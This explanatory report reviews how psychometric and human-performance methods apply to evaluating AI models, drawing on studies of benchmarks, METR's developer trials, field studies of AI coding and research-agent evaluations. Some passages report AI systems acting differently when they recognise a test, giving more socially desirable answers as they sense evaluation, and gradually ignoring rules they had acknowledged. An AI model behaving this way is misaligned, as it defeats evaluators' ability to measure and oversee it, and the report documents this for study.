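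Sühr and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of comparison group. Test designers choose and calibrate their questions using a particular human population, and nobody has shown that the scores mean the same thing outside that population. A person who passes the bar exam is unlikely to invent court cases, but a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers who had cited cases made up by AI. Sühr and colleagues therefore urge researchers to stop treating human tests as measures of human traits in AI, and to develop tests of qualities that distinguish models from one another.

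An average score close to the human average is especially weak evidence that a model answers as people do. On a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, people's averages are often near the middle. Many questionnaires score half of their items in reverse, so a model that gives every item the same answer also averages near the middle.

Sühr and colleagues also don't assume that a test measures the same thing in every model. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so training a model further on law would raise its average without making it more intelligent in general. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, since rankings often stay the same when researchers rebuild a test with new questions. But this stability depends on the models having similar training data, so a comparison between a model and a person on one task may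 not carry over to another.

The poor fit may also come from how researchers gave the test. The human loading reflects how 470 people differ from one another, whereas GPT-4's reflects how one model's answers vary by chance. Nobody would expect 100 questionnaires from one person to have the same structure as questionnaires from 100 people. The team also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, but they report that invariance also failed when they created variation by other means, such as having the model play different characters.

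Studies using other methods have found more human-like structure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that inferred models' values from free text and largely found the arrangement that a standard theory of human values predicts. In another study, models chose what to do in detailed scenarios, and their choices showed coherent relations between traits. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave models a student's answers to one questionnaire and had them predict the student's answers to six others. The larger models reproduced the correlations among the 272 students' answers but exaggerated them. These models have evidently learned how traits correlate in people, but that doesn't mean they have the traits.

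The sceptics have more data on direct questionnaires. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three models and doubted that the traits exist in models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models and concluded that the profiles come mostly from the instrument. One likely cause, reviewed in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), is that models tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers can still look consistent by the usual reliability statistic.

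Only some of this evidence applies to ability. A questionnaire has no right answers, so its score means little unless the answers reflect a trait. On an ability test, a correct ledger is correct however the agent produced it. The wholesaler's claim about signable accounts therefore doesn't depend on the test measuring the same thing in agents and clerks, though a claim that the agent has a clerk's financial judgment would.

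### Which abilities go together

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the structure of abilities in people and models, using published data on people and results from 54 openly available models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. The tasks covered memory, attention, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and confidence.

People who do well on one task tend to do well on related ones, which is one reason psychologists speak of abilities such as working memory. Among 345 people who had done five of the tasks, two working-memory tasks correlated at 0.32, compared with 0.08 among the models. In another group of people, one of these tasks, repeating digits, was almost unrelated (0.06) to the Stroop task, which involves naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word. The correlation between those two tasks was 0.44 in the models.

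The models' scores depended more on size than on any psychological grouping. One dimension accounted for 39% of the variation across the 13 tasks, and it correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of parameter count. Hou and colleagues also tried to predict how a new family of models would do on each task. Adding the family's results on tasks from the same psychological group made the predictions only 3% more accurate, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well.

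Ordinary benchmarks show an even stronger common dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. People's scores on different mental tests also share a general factor, but Sühr and colleagues, like Kearns, suspect that the one in models may largely reflect scale rather than general intelligence.

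Some evidence suggests that abilities have a different structure in models than in people, but it is not conclusive. Across the five tasks, scores clustered by psychological group more in people than in models, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The models tested had at most 141 billion parameters and included none of the leading closed models. People also did the original tasks, often with time limits and from memory, while the models usually still had access to the material.

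### Whether human difficulty predicts model difficulty

How hard people find a task is only a partial guide to how hard agents will find it, although evaluators often assume that tasks hard for people will also be hard for agents. In OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark of complete computer workflows, 76.3% of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for agents, but so were 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. An evaluator who picked only tasks that people find easy would still get many that agents fail.

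How hard a task is for people can be a weak predictor of how hard it is for models. In 2026 research on obfuscated code (code deliberately made hard to read), human and model difficulty correlated only for reasoning models, and weakly, at about 0.24 to 0.30. On SWE-Lancer, the price of a freelance job was unrelated to models' success.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, compared people and chatbots question by question. Differential item functioning is a failure of measurement invariance in a single question. It occurs when two test-takers who did equally well on the rest of the test have different chances of getting that question right because they belong to different groups. One of their two methods fits this equation to each question:

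log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × group + b₃ × (ability × group)

Ability is the score on the other questions, and group is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the question works the same way for both groups. If only b₂ is not zero, one group has the same advantage at every level of ability. If b₃ is not zero, the advantage changes with ability.

The team used a chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and the quantitative part of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots took each test 20 times. The equation flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions.

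On the chemistry test, students averaged 71% and chatbots 76%, but they often did well on different questions. The table shows four of the largest differences.

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 20 | 55% | 100% |
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

Across all 22 questions, students' and chatbots' success rates correlate at about −0.07, so a question's difficulty for students did not predict its difficulty for chatbots. With so few questions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. The format may explain some of the differences, because the test included images and formulas, and each chatbot received it as one PDF and returned only a list of answers. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but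 how much depends on the subject and the test.

These results seem to contradict BRIDGE, which found a close link between human time and difficulty for models. Much of the contradiction disappears when the range of tasks is taken into account. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in a narrower set of tasks is:

narrow correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

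Here *r* is the correlation across the full range, and *u* is the spread of the narrower set divided by the full spread. BRIDGE's R² of 0.81 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. If task lengths in another test have only a fifth of the spread on a logarithmic scale, the correlation falls to about 0.38.

A task that takes people a day is nearly always harder for an agent than one that takes a minute. But the supplier accounts all take about ten hours, so the clerk's times would poorly predict which month-ends the agent will fail. The evaluator can use human time to make sure a test covers a wide range of difficulty, but needs trial runs to find out which tasks of similar length are hard for agents.

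### From one part of the job to the rest

If a clerk can reconcile a supplier account with 200 invoices, her manager can safely assume she can reconcile one with five. People usually learn simple skills before the complex ones that build on them, so success at a difficult task is good evidence that they can also do the easier parts.

Success on one version of a test can imply much less about another version for models than it does for people. In *CogBattery*, models repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but reversed lists of three digits correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The digits stayed visible to the models, so they could repeat a list by copying it, while people had to remember it.

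A model that succeeds at each part may still fail at the whole, as DeliverBench's lower scores for finished packages show. The evaluator should test complete month ends, include a few easy ones, and limit the claim to the work tested.

### Practice, fatigue and speed

People usually do better when they retake a test. In 2007, John Hausknecht and colleagues combined studies of mental ability tests and found a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Test designers therefore prepare a second version for anyone who retakes a test. They also limit the test's length because people get tired.

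Sühr and colleagues point out that a model with fixed weights starts each new run afresh. An evaluator can therefore give it thousands of tasks without fatigue or practice affecting the results. Within a single run, however, earlier material can affect later answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research in which models' questionnaire answers became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they answered more items. The researchers attributed this to models recognising that they were being evaluated.

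Practice within a run also affects models differently from people. In a word-learning task in *CogBattery*, people recalled 7.2 of 16 words in the first round and about 1.5 more in each later round. Models, which still had the list in context, recalled 13.5 words in the first round and then got slightly worse. The evaluator should start every task in a new run unless the real job is continuous. Over longer periods, the equivalent of practice is a developer training the next model on the same tasks.

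People also make more mistakes when they hurry and can slow down when a task is difficult, so a human score means little without a time limit or a record of the time taken. In the Stroop task, a conflicting word raised people's error rate by only 5 percentage points, partly because people respond more slowly when the word and colour conflict. It raised the models' error rate by 37 points. Most of the models had to answer directly, so they could not take longer over the difficult items.

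The closest equivalent of time for a model is the amount of reasoning it does before answering, but more reasoning doesn't reliably mean fewer mistakes, as some results on ShellBench and ARC-AGI-3 show. Elapsed time is even less informative because it depends on how busy the servers are. Evaluators should therefore report scores and costs at several effort levels.

### Typical and maximum performance

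Psychologists distinguish what people can do when they try their hardest from what they normally do. In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared the two among supermarket cashiers. They measured maximum performance by having cashiers process a standard set of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could, and took typical performance from checkout records. The two measures were only weakly related. In 2012, Jeremy Beus and Daniel Whitman combined the available studies and estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between typical and maximum performance.

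Motivation explains much of the gap between people's test results and their performance at work. Almost everyone makes an effort on a short test with someone watching, so the results mainly reflect ability. Over months of ordinary work, the results also depend on how much effort people choose to make.

There is little reason to expect the same explanation to hold for models. An agent doesn't put in less effort after a long week, but its best and typical results can differ because of the harness, the wording of the request, or luck. It may also behave differently if it recognises a test. An employer can rarely observe typical performance in a short test, but an evaluator can give an agent ordinary requests in the customer's harness and average the results. The evaluator can then use elicitation on the same tasks to look for the agent's best performance. The evaluator should report the two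 results separately and shouldn't use the correlation of 0.4 found in people to predict one from the other.

### Models as a population

The statistics of human testing usually assume many independent test-takers from a defined population. A thousand human recruits are separate people, but what counts as a population of models is much less clear. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed whether to treat a model as one individual or as a whole population. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were versions of a few originals.

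Zeinfeld and colleagues treated 20 runs of each of six chatbots as 120 "artificial students". More runs measure each chatbot more precisely, but the sample is still only six chatbots from three companies. The chatbots' scores formed two clusters, one of older chatbots and one of newer ones. The formula for tasks that resemble each other also applies to repeated runs. If runs of the same chatbot correlate at 0.5 (an illustrative number), the 120 runs provide about as much information as 11 independent test-takers.

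Hou and colleagues handled the relatedness of models better by resampling whole model families, so their intervals reflect 23 families instead of 54 models treated as independent. For most practical decisions, the evaluator can avoid the problem by making a claim about one named system. An evaluator who makes a claim about "AI models" in general needs to list the models it covers and account for how closely they are related.

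### Mistakes that coincide

Many companies have a second person check large payments, because two people seldom overlook the same error. Suppose each of them misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. More generally:

chance that both miss an error = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here *p* is the chance that each misses an error, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If *p* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.5, both miss 5.5% of errors, compared with 1% if their misses were uncorrelated.

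People's mistakes aren't fully independent, especially if they had the same training, but models may share far more of their training than people do. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one popular leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

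If three agents all deduct the same unissued credit, their agreement is weak evidence that the deduction is correct. Before using a second agent to check the first, the evaluator should measure how many of the first agent's actual mistakes the second one catches. A program or a person that makes more mistakes overall may still be a better check if those mistakes differ from the first agent's.

### A test case: when thinking makes people worse

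A 2024 study by Ryan Liu and colleagues is a good example of how to test whether a finding about people also holds for models. They chose six tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words, and compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned in writing first.

| Task | Why deliberation hurts people | Effect of written reasoning on models |
|---|---|---|
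| Judge whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar | They look for explicit rules and ignore their feel for the pattern | Large losses, up to 36.3 percentage points |
| Recognise a face | Describing it interferes with visual memory | Lower accuracy |
| Learn labels that include exceptions to a rule | They keep returning to the general rule | Slower learning, with up to 331% more rounds needed |
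| Judge whether two statements contradict each other | Explaining how both could be true makes a contradiction seem plausible | Mixed, with gains for some models |
| Judge how far a glass can tilt before it spills | Words get in the way of imagining the movement | No consistent effect |
| Choose between apartments with many features | They can't keep all the features in mind | Mixed, with gains for some models |

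The human effect carried over clearly to models in the first three tasks but not in the others, probably because only some of its causes apply to models. Looking for an explicit rule can mislead a model as well as a person. But every feature of the apartments remains in the model's prompt, so it doesn't have the same problem with memory. A model also can't imagine tilting a glass the way a person with a body can.

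An evaluator can use the same procedure for any finding about people by identifying its probable cause, asking whether that cause exists in the model, and then changing only that factor to see whether the score changes. The largest loss in the 2024 study came from comparing o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with GPT-4o answering directly, so some of the loss may come from other differences between the models.

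Later models have often gained from reasoning, as they usually did on ShellBench. In *CogBattery*, only the three models with built-in reasoning did well on a task that requires tracking a sequence of letters. These results don't show whether reasoning would still make current models less accurate on the hidden grammar or the faces. An evaluator can test this by rerunning the original tasks with reasoning on and off.

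### Failures that don't look human

Many findings about people also hold for models, at least in direction. In the letter task in *CogBattery*, the test-taker says whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Both people and models are more likely to wrongly report a match when the letter matches one in a different nearby position than when it doesn't. On a memory task, a warning about misleading words reduced false recognition by about 5 percentage points in both people and models. On METR's tasks, those that take people longer are generally harder for agents.

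Models and people can show an effect in the same direction but make different mistakes. On the letter task, models wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warned in 2024 against treating every such difference as incompetence, a tendency they call anthropocentric bias. They describe two forms of it. One is overlooking an incidental feature of a test that prevents a capable model from showing what it can do. The other is dismissing a model's way of solving a problem because a person would solve it differently.

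The confidence results in *CogBattery* are an example of the first form. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did. But the probabilities that the models assigned to the two possible answers separated right from wrong about as well as people's confidence did, so the models had useful information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence didn't reflect. Many models also placed the same bet on every answer, which looked like a lack of insight. When Hou and colleagues swapped the labels on the bets, most of these models mainly stuck to the same label, so the test had measured a preference for a letter.

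The second form could affect the supplier accounts. An agent might compare every payment with every invoice at once, whereas a clerk would go through one supplier at a time. If the ledger is correct and someone can audit it, the agent should not fail because its method is unusual.

An evaluator can't blame the test for every failure. If an incidental feature caused the failure, removing it should improve performance. On the letter task, Hou and colleagues separately analyzed the models that could tell matches from other letters better than chance, and found just as large an excess of false matches. Whether the evaluator should remove such a feature also depends on the claim being tested. A vague request can keep a model from showing its best performance, but such requests may be part of the wholesaler's ordinary work.

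## Checking scores against real work

So far, the evaluator has compared the agent's test results only with other test results, from more runs, other agents, or accountants working on the same files. The wholesaler wants to know whether its books will be right and how much of the clerk's time the agent will save. Predicting these outcomes from a test score requires evidence from outside the test. Researchers collect it in three main ways, and the table shows how each applies to the supplier accounts.

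| Design | At the wholesaler | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | A coin flip decides, for each supplier, whether the clerk may use the agent | Whether access to the agent changes her time or her errors | What would happen with other staff, newer models, or work she keeps out of the trial |
| Observation of a deployed system | The company starts using the agent and compares its records from before and after | Changes over many months, including who ends up checking the work | Whether the agent or something else caused the changes |
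| Closely watched single project | An accountant follows the agent through one month end and reads its records | Where the work goes wrong, and often why | How often it goes wrong |

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

In the first half of 2025, METR ran the best-known randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug. The tasks took about two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

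The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI couldn't affect what counted as a task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, which can increase without anyone getting more done. In METR's trial, developers with access to AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the work to take. The trial measured time instead:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

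| | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had saved them time. An employer who relies on a staff survey could also wrongly conclude that AI saved time.

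The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, so lack of practice with it may not explain the result. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations: the developers expected too much of AI, knew their projects very well, worked on large and complex code, got unreliable suggestions, and relied on unwritten knowledge that the AI didn't have. Several of these would matter less on a small new project, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to programmers in general.

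### Why the trial became harder to repeat

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no change.

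METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 35%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with the 60% saving, the trial will measure a saving of only about 27%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI.

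Time per task is also less informative when people run several agents at once. Suppose two tasks would each take a developer 90 minutes without AI. With two agents working at the same time, each task might take two hours from start to finish. That is a third longer per task, but the developer finishes both in two hours instead of three.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this trial design "now unreliable" and says that newer models materially speed up developers. In the more cautious full update, METR considers a speedup likely but treats the data as very weak evidence of its size.

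METR is considering assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks. But even more AI enthusiasts might then refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. Another option is to give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would also prevent developers from holding tasks back, but METR would no longer be measuring how they do their own work.

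### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether strong scores on biology benchmarks carry over to physical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with leading models from mid-2025. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with the models and 6.6% of those without had completed the main sequence of work, a difference that was not statistically significant.

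So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate would require more than 300 people in each group, and this trial had 76 and 77. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all the tasks, in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models may have helped somewhat or not at all, but a very large benefit is unlikely.

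Hong and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between benchmarks and real-world usefulness. A benchmark tests the model's answers, while their trial tested whether beginners could get good answers and carry them out by hand. The result can't be extended to experts or later models.

### What happened after companies and developers adopted AI

Records from ordinary work cover more people and longer periods than these trials. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers there. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

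Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same month, which lowered their main estimate to 1.46 times. Only about 12% came when a developer first adopted the tools. The rest grew with use, although productive developers may also use AI more. Two stricter methods estimated average gains after adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

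The number of pull requests at the company roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, but that measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet.

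The number of pull requests also measures output rather than value. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But longer code isn't necessarily more useful, as METR's trial showed. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was keen on AI and set no limit on spending.

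*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines whether extra code leads to more finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may use it privately. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

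The usual comparison of a 180% increase in commits with a 30% increase in releases is slightly unfair. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, points out that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for unattended agents, which can't publish software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose 140%, still far more than releases. In four app marketplaces, the total use of new apps in the first three months after release also didn't increase, even though the number of new apps had generally risen.

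Demirer and colleagues did not assign the tools at random, so a developer may have adopted one as a busy period began. To check for this, they matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and repeated the analysis with tools that don't use AI. They had little direct evidence of quality and none on software that companies use only internally.

### Following two research projects

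In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, so the agents couldn't have seen the results in training or found them online. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the work. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments.

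The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that the experiments didn't support, and unclear writing.

Kirgis and colleagues read the records and identified five recurring problems:

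- **Judgment:** The agents didn't recognise what a publishable result required, and drew broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets.
- **Creativity:** When reviews by other AI tools criticised the design of the research, the agents mostly added caveats or made narrower claims.
- **Backtracking:** They corrected individual experiments but never restarted a failing project. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
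- **Resources:** Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- **Instructions:** They gradually stopped following rules they had acknowledged at the start, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

A benchmark that scored only the engineering might have rated these agents highly. The two projects also show that an agent can continue to do good technical work for days after making a bad decision about what to investigate, which overall pass rates can't show.

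Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, however. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. There was also no human baseline. The original authors had worked for months, so nobody knows what a capable researcher would have produced in six days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Their coauthors were too pessimistic about technical errors, which nine of eleven expected to leave the agents stuck, and too optimistic about the reviews, with a median forecast of a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

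The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness and saw most of the same problems, so these are probably not specific to one model or harness. However, this agent overspent rather than underspent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

### Why good scores may not lead to good results

One explanation is that benchmark tasks don't represent real work. The Remote Labor Index and the study of maintainers' decisions both support this. So do Kirgis and colleagues' projects, in which agents handled the kind of engineering that benchmarks test but failed at the open-ended part. Epoch AI uses chess to show how much the choice of tasks matters. If researchers had measured time horizons in chess, computers of the early 1990s might have appeared capable of work that takes people hours or days. But unrepresentative tasks can't fully explain the gap between commits and releases,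 because Demirer and colleagues measured both in real work.

AI's lack of context helps explain METR's 2025 result. Developers using AI slowed down more on tasks they knew well and reported that it didn't use their unwritten knowledge of the project. A study by He and colleagues found a similar pattern. Adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Newer code also uses more modern technology, so the difference may not be due to context alone.

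Real jobs also bundle duties. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, by METR's Joel Becker (2025), gives the example of a job with two parts, where AI can do the first part faster but can't do the second. If the second part requires knowing how the first was done, a person may save time by doing both. Demirer and colleagues provide broader evidence, estimating an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. At zero, extra code would be useless without more human work. For instance, if writing code takes a third of the time needed for a release, even instant code would allow at most 50% more releases.

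Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for these studies' results. It may explain why the software company took ten months to reach its target and why AI's effects on the whole economy are still hard to see. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US but has raised quarterly code output by only 3.6%. Wider adoption should increase that gain. But the developers in METR's trial already had the tools, and their speed showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Demirer and colleagues also measured developers who had adopted AI, so slow adoption can't explain why their releases grew much less than their commits.

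The remaining explanations are reliability and the effort of checking, which are closely related because an unreliable agent requires more checking. In METR's 2025 trial, developers accepted less than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Data from He and colleagues show the same effort for a whole company. None of these studies isolates one explanation, but the large field studies make bottlenecks in human work the best-supported explanation for software. The evidence on context and reliability comes mainly from a small trial with old models.

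### When delegating a task saves time

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how reliability and checking interact. Suppose a task takes a person four hours and an agent succeeds at it 50% of the time. The person reviews each result for half an hour and catches 90% of the failures. When they catch one, they do the whole task themselves.

hours saved = T − r − f × c × T − f × (1 − c) × L

Here *T* is the time the person would need without the agent, *r* is the review time, *f* is the failure rate, *c* is the share of failures that the review catches, and *L* is the number of hours lost to each uncaught failure.

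Not counting the time lost to uncaught failures, delegating saves an average of 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.7 hours per task. An agent that fails half the time can therefore still be useful. But nobody catches the failure in 5% of tasks. If each of these failures wastes more than 34 hours (1.7 / 0.05), delegating loses time overall.

The saving also depends on who would otherwise do the work. If the task takes a newcomer four hours but an experienced employee only one, delegating it saves the experienced employee about three minutes. This is one way an agent with a four-hour time horizon could be of little use to an expert.

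Less careful review can make the agent look better to a company that records hours but ignores later errors. If the reviewer catches only 70% of failures in the same half hour, they redo less work, and the apparent saving rises from 1.7 hours to 2.1. But the saving now disappears if each uncaught failure wastes as little as 14 hours.

Becker suggests that developers may need AI to be right 95% to 99% of the time before they can accept its work without spending much time checking. He offers this as a possible explanation, not a measured threshold, and the formula shows that it depends on the cost of mistakes. Skipping the review pays only if:

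f < r / (c × (L − T))

If a review catches 90% of failures and each failure it misses wastes 34 hours, the agent has to succeed more than about 98% of the time. If each missed failure wastes 100 hours, the agent has to succeed more than 99.4% of the time.

The calculation leaves out the time spent instructing the agent and assumes that the reviewer never rejects good work. It also assumes that a failed attempt has no value, although a person can often repair one faster than they could do the task from scratch.

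### What people can say on the basis of a score

The table gives careful wording for four results, along with claims that go too far. The supplier-accounts result is the illustrative one from the 24 month-ends.

| Result | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| 81% on the supplier accounts | "In this harness, we estimate that the agent produces accounts a finance manager would sign in 81% of month ends like those tested (95% interval: 62% to 100%)." | "The agent can do 81% of the clerk's job." |
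| A 50% time horizon of four hours | "On tasks like METR's, mostly in software, we expect the agent to succeed about half the time when a skilled newcomer would need four hours." | "The agent can work alone for four hours" or "The agent saves four hours." |
| 19% more time in METR's 2025 trial | "With AI tools from early 2025, 16 experienced developers took about 19% longer on projects they knew well." | "AI makes programmers slower." |
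| 180% more commits on GitHub | "Developers who adopted all three kinds of AI tool saved changes to their code nearly three times as often." | "AI makes developers nearly three times as productive." |

If the wholesaler wants to say how many hours the agent saves, it needs its own trial. It closes its books only 12 times a year, but it has several dozen suppliers, so each month it can flip a coin for each supplier to decide whether the clerk uses the agent. The company should record the time the clerk and manager spend on each supplier, including reviews and corrections, and keep counting errors found in later months.
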